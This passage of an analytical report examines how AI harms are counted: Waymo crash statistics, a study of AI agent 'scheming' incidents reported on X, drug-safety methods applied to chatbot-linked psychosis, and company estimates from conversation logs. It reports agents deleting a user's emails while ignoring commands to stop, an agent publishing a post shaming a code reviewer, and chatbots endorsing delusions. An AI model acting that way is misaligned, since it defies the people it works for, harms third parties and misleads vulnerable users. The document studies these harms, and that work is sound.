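A falling rate still doesn't show whether the cars are safer than people. That depends on how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Waymo estimates this using average human drivers in the cities where it operates, and counts crashes whoever was at fault. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, or roughly 78 instead of 435. In an analysis of 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

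Waymo has a stake in these results, but it says its crash counts follow the timetable of the mandatory federal reports, so outsiders can check them. Crashes by human drivers are harder to count because people often settle a dented bumper without calling the police, whereas a self-driving car company has to report many minor collisions. A direct comparison would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) mention that California's police records systematically miss crashes that damage only property. The company stopped displaying comparisons based on police-reported crashes and now concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

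Analysts can also raise the human crash figure to allow for unreported crashes, but the size of the adjustment then affects the result. Suppose a benchmark assumes that a third of human injury crashes never reach the police, and self-driving cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes than that benchmark. For every 100 human crashes in the benchmark, the police would have recorded 67, and the self-driving cars would have had 18. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be 73 per cent, which still strongly favours the self-driving cars. The adjustment should matter less for serious injuries, which people usually report.

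### Reports of scheming on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI agents "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory experiments, some of which critics had called contrived. The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which users shared screenshots or links showing what an AI system had done.

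The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded most of them and kept 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Many showed only misalignment or only concealment, so the researchers call the incidents "scheming-related".

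In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that wrote and published a blog post shaming a volunteer at a popular programming library who had rejected its proposed code. These cases are valuable whatever the trend, because they show that such behaviour occurs outside experiments.

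The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. This makes it less likely that incidents rose only because people were talking more about AI misbehaviour. If the growth in posts that passed the screening measures the growth in reporting, exposure and harm per use together account for the remaining factor of about 2.9.

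Greater use of agents could account for the whole increase. Several models built for long tasks came out during this period, as did OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in March as in October, misbehaviour per task didn't rise. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks there were. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that they don't have this number and that wider use, a change in the models' behaviour or a change in reporting could each explain the increase. The increase is highly statistically significant, which rules out random variation in the daily counts but doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

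The count also depends on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark. If users began to post fuller screenshots, many cases that previously would have scored 4 would pass, even if the agents' behavior had not changed. The classifier agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, but the test used only 52 posts. Some incidents may also be plain mistakes, since an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions.

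The researchers' institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. It logged 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described the models as deceiving users and bypassing safeguards at a record pace. But the original study found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. Unless the counting rules have changed since then, July was no worse than late winter, and the count nearly doubled because June's was low.

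Public counts of agent misbehaviour can also jump when agents have not become more dangerous, because companies disclose incidents they already had on record. Citing a report by Axios, Marcus (2026) wrote in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that the known number of security incidents involving AI agents went from "dozens" to tens of thousands within days in September 2026. The new figure covered more than one company, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

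## Judging cause and finding signals: methods from drug and product safety

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects for decades. Assessors study individual cases to judge whether the drug probably caused the reaction, and statisticians search the whole collection for combinations of drug and reaction that appear unusually often. Neither method requires knowing how many people use the drug, and regulators seldom treat the number of reports as a measure of danger. Researchers could try both methods on reports about chatbots, but some steps that work for drugs don't work for chatbots.

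### Scoring a single case

Doctors disagree a good deal when they judge causes by instinct. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, had two physicians and four pharmacists sort 63 published cases of suspected drug reactions into definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Agreement between pairs of raters was poor (kappa 0.21 to 0.37). The same raters then scored the cases on a ten-question form, now called the Naranjo scale, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86.

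Each answer on the form has a score, and "don't know" always scores 0. A reaction counts as definite if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is 0 or less. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and the liver, prints the form with instructions.

In an invented case, a man of 30 with no psychiatric history talks to a chatbot for an hour a day in January and six hours a night by March. He sleeps badly and smokes cannabis at weekends. In April he becomes convinced that the chatbot is conscious and has chosen him to announce it, and a psychiatrist confirms that he is delusional. His sister deletes the app, he starts sleeping again, and the conviction fades within three weeks without medication. In July he reinstalls the app, and the conviction returns two weeks later. The table shows how two reasonable assessors, one who suspects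 the chatbot and one who is sceptical, might score this case.

| Question | Yes | No | Suspects the chatbot | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did it begin after the drug was given? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the drug was stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the drug was restarted? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
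| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return when a placebo was given? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly to such a drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
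| Total | | | 9 (definite) | 2 (possible) |

The two assessors agree on every fact, yet one calls the link definite and the other merely possible.

Question 5 accounts for three of the seven points separating the two assessors. The sceptic thinks that cannabis or lost sleep could have made the man psychotic without any chatbot. The other assessor thinks the cannabis use was too light to matter and that he lost sleep because he was up all night chatting. Under LiverTox's instructions, a risk factor doesn't count as an alternative cause, but that rule can't settle whether the lost sleep was a risk factor or an alternative cause. Naranjo and colleagues found that this question produced the most disagreement among their own raters. It can also change the verdict on an ordinary drug. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes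 a patient whose case scored 4, or "possible", because other drugs might have contributed. Ruling those drugs out would have raised the score to 7, or "probable".

Improvement after stopping use is a fair test if nothing else changes at the same time. That is rare, because a family that takes away the phone usually also gets the person to sleep or see a doctor. Ms A, the patient in San Francisco whose delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, would get no point here because the instructions exclude improvement that follows treatment of the illness.

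A return of symptoms on restarting is normally among the best evidence in a single case, but it can mislead even with drugs. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* reports on a patient whose depression returned when doctors raised the dose again after a two-week break. The drug's level halves in about a week, so roughly a quarter remained in the patient's body, and the doctors treated the relapse as supporting evidence rather than proof. The break in the example was also incomplete, since the chatbot may have stored the man's earlier conversations and he certainly remembers them. The company may also have changed the model between April and July, and the man chose to reinstall the app, perhaps because he was already relapsing.

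The dose question has the same weakness, because becoming ill may lead a person to chat for longer. Chatbot use has no equivalent of a blood level, and patients in ordinary psychiatric care are not given placebo chatbots.

The questions on timing and objective evidence apply readily to chatbots, but they are too easy to satisfy. Anyone who falls ill after starting to use a chatbot gets two points for timing, and a psychiatrist's diagnosis adds a third. Subtracting a point for other possible causes still leaves a score of 2. Most first episodes of psychosis that would have occurred among chatbot users anyway would therefore count as "possible" reactions to the chatbot.

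The main alternative to the Naranjo scale is the WHO-UMC system, which doesn't use points. It comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization. According to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, the assessor weighs the whole case and chooses one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (while awaiting more information) or unassessable. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, which applied the system to a treatment that isn't a drug, summarises the criteria. "Possible" requires reasonable timing but allows for other explanations. "Probable" also requires a reasonable response to stopping the treatment, where that applies, and the exclusion of other causes. For "certain", there should be supporting evidence from restarting the treatment, if it was restarted, and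 a clear clinical or pharmacological pattern.

The man in the example is a "possible" case, or a "probable" one if the assessor can rule out cannabis as the cause and treats the lost sleep as part of the chatbot's effect. That seems about right to me on a plain reading of the criteria, and less misleading than a score of 9.

Neither system has proved very consistent outside the teams that designed it. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, a study of hospital patients, kappa was 0.20 for the Naranjo scale and 0.36 for the WHO-UMC system. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver reactions in which two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45 per cent. As Naranjo and colleagues point out, raters can also agree and all be wrong, and no independent test shows which reactions a drug caused.

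The scale is more useful for chatbots as a list of information to collect than as a score. The Human Line Project's form for relatives has no question about whether the person stopped using the chatbot, what happened next, or whether they were taking drugs or losing sleep. An assessor could rate few of those reports above "possible" and would have to call many unassessable.

### Finding unusual combinations

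The Uppsala Monitoring Centre usually needs more than one case before it announces a signal, according to its page *Clinical assessment*. Regulators decide which cases to read together by looking for disproportionate reporting, where a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual measures, including the reporting odds ratio, one of the simplest.

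Suppose a register holds 1,000 reports of harm from chatbots, 200 of them about a product called Chatbot A:

| | Delusions | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 140 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 710 |

The odds that a report about Chatbot A concerns delusions are 60 to 140. For the other chatbots they are 90 to 710. The reporting odds ratio is one divided by the other:

reporting odds ratio = (60 / 140) / (90 / 710) ≈ 3.4

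*Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of a cancer treatment, gives the standard formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval, in which a, b, c and d are the four numbers in the table:

interval = exp( ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

The interval here is 2.3 to 4.9. By a common convention, a combination deserves attention if it has at least three reports and its whole interval lies above 1, so this one qualifies.

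The calculation doesn't require the number of users. Both kinds of report about Chatbot A come from the same users, so dividing one count by the other cancels out their number. It also cancels out any tendency of those users to complain more than other people, as long as that tendency applies equally to both kinds of report.

The division can't remove a change that affects only one of the four numbers. The table below starts from the same register and changes one number at a time, while the risk of delusions stays the same.

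| What changes | A: delusions | A: other | Others: delusions | Others: other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 140 | 90 | 710 | 3.4 |
| A newspaper story doubles reports of delusions about A | 120 | 140 | 90 | 710 | 6.8 |
| A's maker fixes a privacy fault, and other reports halve | 60 | 70 | 90 | 710 | 6.8 |
| A lawsuit against a rival triples reports of delusions about the others | 60 | 140 | 270 | 710 | 1.1 |

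So a safer product can have a higher ratio, and publicity about a competitor can make a signal disappear. A ratio of 3.4 doesn't mean that Chatbot A is 3.4 times as likely to cause delusions. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratio to compare products' safety and warn that a low ratio doesn't show that a product is safe.

The distortion can be large. *A Noisy Signal?* (Tezel Yalçın, Yalçın and colleagues, 2026) examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that linked the painkiller paracetamol to autism, mostly after use in pregnancy. The FDA received fewer than 30 a year up to 2022, then 562 in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 1,051 in 2025, a year in which American politicians urged pregnant women to avoid the drug. The reporting odds ratio was 69.8, with an interval of 66.1 to 73.8. That is too high to be due to chance, but publicity and lawsuits can produce such a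 result. A meta-analysis cited in the paper, which used physician-confirmed diagnoses, found an odds ratio of only 1.10, with an interval that included 1.

Tezel Yalçın and colleagues also found that consumers had submitted 98.6 per cent of the reports, compared with 71.9 per cent of all autism reports in the database. If doctors had been seeing the link in their patients, they should have submitted more of the reports. A register of chatbot harms that received reports only from users and relatives could not be checked this way.

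Publicity may produce symptoms as well as reports, because people can develop real symptoms when they expect them (the "nocebo" effect). *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* studied patients in New Zealand after a switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Reports of adverse reactions averaged 6 a month before any media coverage and 79 a month while television was covering the story.

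Analysts can calculate the ratio month by month to see whether it rose before or after the news coverage, and they can read the individual accounts. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found that publicity interferes less with signal detection than people once thought. They think the method works best for events that are rare overall but often caused by drugs, and they prefer health records for events that are common anyway, such as heart attacks. Psychosis and suicide are closer to heart attacks in this respect. The belief that one's chatbot is conscious is more distinctive, so the method would probably work better for detecting it.

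### Four alarms and what became of them

In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By 7 July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, an obstruction in which part of the bowel folds into another. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared these with the number expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the usual rate 14 to 16 infants would have developed the obstruction within a week of a dose. Only 12 of the reported cases occurred within that week, so the count alone did not suggest that the vaccine was causing the obstruction.

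The pattern was more worrying, because 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after their first. This clustering was weaker evidence than it looked, since doctors may be more likely to suspect a vaccine when an illness follows within days. But CDC also knew that many cases go unreported, and it had two other sources. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with a usual rate of 51 in New York. At a California health provider, recently vaccinated infants had 5.7 times the risk of unvaccinated ones, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. CDC called the evidence inconclusive and recommended postponing the vaccine until November, when it expected to have more data.

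The larger studies confirmed the link. In one study cited in CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, infants were 37 times as likely to have the obstruction three to seven days after a first dose as unvaccinated infants. In another, they were 30 times as likely. The absolute increase was small, at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. By the end of that year the reporting system had received 112 reports, and doctors or medical records confirmed the obstruction in 98 of them. Here publicity brought forward mostly genuine cases, which assessors could verify because the condition shows up on a scan.

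Later research did not support women's reports of disease from silicone breast implants. In the 1990s, many American women reported that their implants had given them connective-tissue diseases such as lupus. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), a review requested by Congress, found no link. California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS* quoted a campaigner who distrusted the result because manufacturers had paid for the underlying studies. But in a later government study, described in the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Study Finds No Conclusive Evidence that Breast Implants Affect Development* (2004), two rheumatologists checked the records of the many women who reported a connective-tissue disease and thought that few of them probably had one.

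Some of the women's concerns were justified. *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say About the Safety* (Zuckerman and Lieberman, 2005) points out that the same review found frequent local complications, including pain and rupture, which received little attention. In 2011 the FDA also warned of a possible link to a rare lymphoma that grows in the scar tissue around an implant. Later research linked it mainly to implants with a textured surface, and the manufacturer Allergan recalled its textured implants in 2019. Because this cancer is so rare and appears right next to the implant, a modest number of cases was enough to raise concern.

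Complaints that Toyota cars accelerated by themselves surged after a crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator and some pedals could stick, but many drivers suspected the electronics. The US road safety regulator brought in NASA engineers, who reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous acceleration drivers described, though they could not rule one out. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota after a software expert testified to defects in the code. Drivers were right that some cars accelerated dangerously, but investigators did not confirm the electronic cause that many suspected.

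The regulator missed a real defect in General Motors cars. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip out of position on the road, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007 one of the regulator's officials proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open, but colleagues decided against it, partly because the Cobalt's record did not stand out from those of similar cars. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for more than a hundred deaths. A GM engineer had approved a better switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which made it much harder for investigators to see why newer cars behaved differently.

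The reports that proved right about a cause described a specific event that somebody could check, such as an obstruction on a scan, a tumour beside an implant or an airbag that stayed shut. The suspicions that investigators failed to confirm concerned illnesses with many other causes, or a fault that left no trace. Neither publicity nor the number of reports was a good guide. Both kinds of case attracted publicity, and the number of reports was unremarkable for the vaccine and for the Cobalt.

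These four episodes can't show how often such alarms are right. They are well known because they ended in a scandal or a withdrawal, and each had an investigation large enough to produce an answer. Regulators dismiss many other suspicions within weeks, and nobody hears of them again. Some real defects are presumably never discovered.

### Extending the Yellow Card to chatbots

In the UK, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through the Yellow Card scheme. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the scheme to record mental health harms from AI. It already takes reports about software and AI, but the MHRA's powers over software mainly concern medical devices, and companies don't sell general chatbots as medical devices.

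Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the necessary knowledge is scattered. Clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers have access to the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have powers but no signal to act on. Under their proposal, clinicians would report cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix faults, and regulators would check that the fixes were made.

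They also want psychiatrists to take a "technological history", much as they already ask about alcohol and drugs. It would cover which systems the patient used, for how long and at what times of day, whether the chatbot influenced important decisions, and how the patient responded to a period without it. The answers would fill several gaps in the Naranjo scale, including timing, dose and improvement on stopping, and make reports from different hospitals easier to compare.

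Experience in other industries suggests that one channel for reporting AI incidents would not be enough. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. They cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. One central system supplies most of these reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff often add details missing from the original report. Wei and Heim also warn that a single system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report their own mistakes. A chatbot company facing lawsuits over suicides likewise has a clear reason to disclose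 as little as it can.

Even a well-run scheme would lack the consistent product and known dose that drug regulators take for granted. One tablet of a medicine is chemically the same as the next, and the packet states the dose. A company can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name, as GM changed its switch without changing the part number. Time spent chatting is the closest measure of dose, but an hour discussing recipes is not equivalent to an hour discussing secret missions.

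Morrin and colleagues ran into this problem. They had an approximate date of onset for 86 of their 185 cases, and most of these began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it can't directly explain illnesses that began in August. The memory feature might, but so might the growing number of users or the press coverage that summer. The form for relatives has a question about the platform but not the model version, which many relatives wouldn't know.

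Few professionals also report chatbot harms. Radiologists had confirmed the obstruction in all 15 of the first rotavirus reports, whereas most reports about chatbots come from users and families and include no diagnosis. Psychiatrists could improve on this by asking new patients about chatbots and recording the answers. But neither they nor their patients can usually tell which model replied in a particular conversation, what instructions the company had given it, or what it had stored from earlier conversations, so investigators need the company's records.

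## What platform logs and clinical records add

Chatbot companies store conversations whether or not anybody complains about them, and hospitals keep notes on every patient they treat. Both therefore have records of people who never contacted a support group or an incident database. These records also come with a total, such as weekly users or yearly patients, which collections of reports lack.

These records also have gaps. A log holds only what the user typed and what the chatbot replied, so it rarely shows whether the user was already ill or later went to hospital. Clinical notes cover only people in treatment, and they mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or a clinician asked. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony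 except ChatGPT* (2026). Her therapist's notes would presumably not have included those thoughts. OpenAI had the conversations but would not have learned from them what happened to her afterwards.

### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The last column of the table applies its percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

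| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for messages is also broader than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

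*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the psychosis figure came from a statistical sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. By then GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions, had replaced GPT-4o as the default. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the spring and early summer, when many of the best-known delusional spirals took place.

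OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change substantially as its methods improved. Its later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports better test results but no new estimate of how many users are in crisis. People still cite the 2025 percentages, although ChatGPT has since gained users and changed its default model.

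OpenAI also estimated from the logs that, in real conversations, ChatGPT replies that fell short of the company's standards had become 65 per cent less common for both psychosis and suicide since the August version of GPT-5. This is more relevant to ordinary users than a fall in deliberately difficult tests. But OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the fall could be from 60 bad replies in a hundred to 21, or from one in a hundred to about one in 300.

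### A rare condition and an imperfect detector

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of people's conversations, so a company needs software to flag the worrying ones. OpenAI warns of a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are cases) and recall (the share of real cases that the software flags), and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find most of the real cases.

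Even a very low rate of false alarms matters when almost nobody has the condition. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the detector correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of users is then:

flagged share = true prevalence × recall + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (recall − (1 − specificity))

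Suppose a detector flags 0.07 per cent of 800 million users and catches 90 per cent of real cases. The table shows how many real cases there would be at four levels of specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms | Correct flags | Real cases, including missed ones | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 560,000 | 622,000 | 0.08% |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 480,000 | 533,000 | 0.07% |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 160,000 | 178,000 | 0.02% |
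| 99.93% | 560,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the detector's flags would be wrong even if it correctly classified 99.95 per cent of healthy users. If its specificity were 0.02 percentage points lower, the same 560,000 flags could occur without any real cases. The suicide figure is a little less sensitive to such errors because it is larger. With the same recall and a specificity of 99.95 per cent, 0.15 per cent flagged would mean a true prevalence of about 0.11 per cent.

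The detector could also miss many more people than in this example. If it caught only half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true prevalence of psychosis and mania would be 0.14 per cent, twice the flagged share.

OpenAI does not state whether it corrected its 0.07 per cent for false alarms. It could have had clinicians read a sample of the flagged conversations and, if they confirmed 29 per cent of the sample, multiplied the flagged share by 0.29. The table applies only if 0.07 per cent is the uncorrected share.

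Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. In the third row of the table, the detector misses about 18,000 people among the nearly 800 million it didn't flag. A clinician who picked unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of about 45,000 people to expect to find one missed case. A company can shorten the search by focusing on conversations the detector almost flagged, but it will still miss people who show no obvious signs.

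The detector is also more likely to wrongly flag people who write more. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, its errors are independent, and a single flagged message is enough to count the user. Someone who sends 50 messages a week then has a 0.05 per cent chance of being wrongly counted that week, while someone who sends 500 has a 0.5 per cent chance. The heavier user would be ten times as likely to be wrongly counted as psychotic, even if psychosis had nothing to do with how much people write. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns flagged messages into a count of users, so it is unclear how much this affects its estimate.

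Measuring a detector's specificity also requires a correct answer to compare its output with. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They may agree more often about whether a user seems psychotic, but their ordinary disagreements could easily amount to a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Distress that users bring to a chatbot

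Even a perfect detector would count people who show signs of psychosis while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. It would count both someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions hearing voices, and someone who became ill after months of flattery from the chatbot. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT causes psychosis in 560,000 people every week.

Comparing OpenAI's figure with the ordinary rate of new illness can involve the same mistake. Jongsma and colleagues' pooled rate of first psychotic episodes is 26.6 per 100,000 adults a year, or about 0.5 a week. OpenAI's figure of 70 per 100,000 users a week is almost 140 times as high. But the first rate covers people only when they first become ill, while the second covers anyone who shows signs in a given week, including people with long-standing illnesses and people with mania.

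The low percentage also does not mean that few people are at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people would show no signs of illness in an average week, so a detector based on such signs would not count them.

The order of events in a person's log can suggest where the distress came from. If a man writes in his first message that his neighbours are spying on him, he brought that belief to the chatbot. If he spent a year asking about recipes and then adopted a theory the chatbot had suggested, the chatbot looks more like a source, though he may have been falling ill for other reasons. OpenAI's weekly percentages don't show this order, because they combine people at every stage of an illness.

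### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Anthropic's researchers avoided part of this problem by looking at what the chatbot did as well as how the user seemed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

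A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual users' messages.

Severe potential for "reality distortion" appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation counted if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, so some may have involved nothing resembling psychosis. In others, Claude endorsed stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", or assured users that they were prophets or gods.

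"Potential" means that the conversation could distort someone's beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that it had done so, such as a user who thanked Claude for opening their eyes and then ended a relationship or prepared a public announcement. They found signs of this "actualised" reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720. That is about one in ten of the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. Because the team checked moderate cases as well, dividing 0.048 by the 0.076 per cent for severe potential doesn't give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

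Sharma and colleagues think that 0.048 per cent is probably a minimum, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms could also make the figure too high. For example, a user who writes that "the puzzle pieces are fitting together" may have adopted a delusion or may be enjoying a detective story. Anthropic describes these cases as having reasonable evidence of an effect, but not as confirmed.

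The check on the model's ratings was also too loose for such a rare category. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human rating, but a severe rating of a moderate case counts as agreement under this standard. Moderate potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.41 per cent of conversations. If the model had mistakenly rated one in ten of these as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.076 per cent rated severe.

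The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 40 per cent of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion app could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it responded to each kind of request in the same way. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but this assumes that its users and replies resemble Claude's.

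These are also rates per conversation, and one person may have dozens of conversations. The analysis treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether anyone became more convinced over several weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk often builds this way, without a single tipping point. OpenAI has begun to keep short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. OpenAI intends them to improve replies, but similar notes might help researchers count people at risk instead of conversations.

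### Conversations that users chose to rate

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Pressing either button sends the full conversation to Anthropic, which keeps it for longer. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

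The rated conversations are a self-selected sample within a company's own logs. Anthropic says the sample probably contains too many unusually good or bad conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but people's reasons for giving ratings may also have changed.

Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one year, including 500 complaints about failures such as broken code and 20 conversations with potential for distortion. The next year the model makes half as many coding mistakes, so there are 250 fewer complaints, and everything else stays the same. The 20 conversations rise from 2 per cent of the sample to 2.7 per cent, although they are no more common.

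Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, since the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise followed the release of two new Claude models but was spread over several months, so the models alone are less likely to have caused it.

The ratings are more informative about why victims stay silent. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were below average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, but above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

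People in that position have no reason to complain. This fits the Human Line Project's reports, in which relatives described loss of insight far more often than the affected people did. A company also can't rely on its feedback button to find delusions, because the users who most need help may be sending praise.

### Measuring risk factors instead of harm

Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) that companies shouldn't try to detect psychological harm from logs, because it may develop over many conversations and depends on circumstances that the logs don't contain. For example, an affectionate reply may be harmless to one person and deepen another's isolation. They instead propose monitoring the chatbot's behavior, which the company can observe and change.

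The detector looks for eight chatbot behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it appeals to its own needs to keep the user talking, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

In the best version, a classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. On human-labelled replies, its average precision was 0.86 and its average recall 0.76, so it was usually right when it flagged something but missed about a quarter of the examples. The researchers had generated these replies with prompts meant to provoke the eight behaviours, which makes the task easier than finding rare examples in ordinary traffic.

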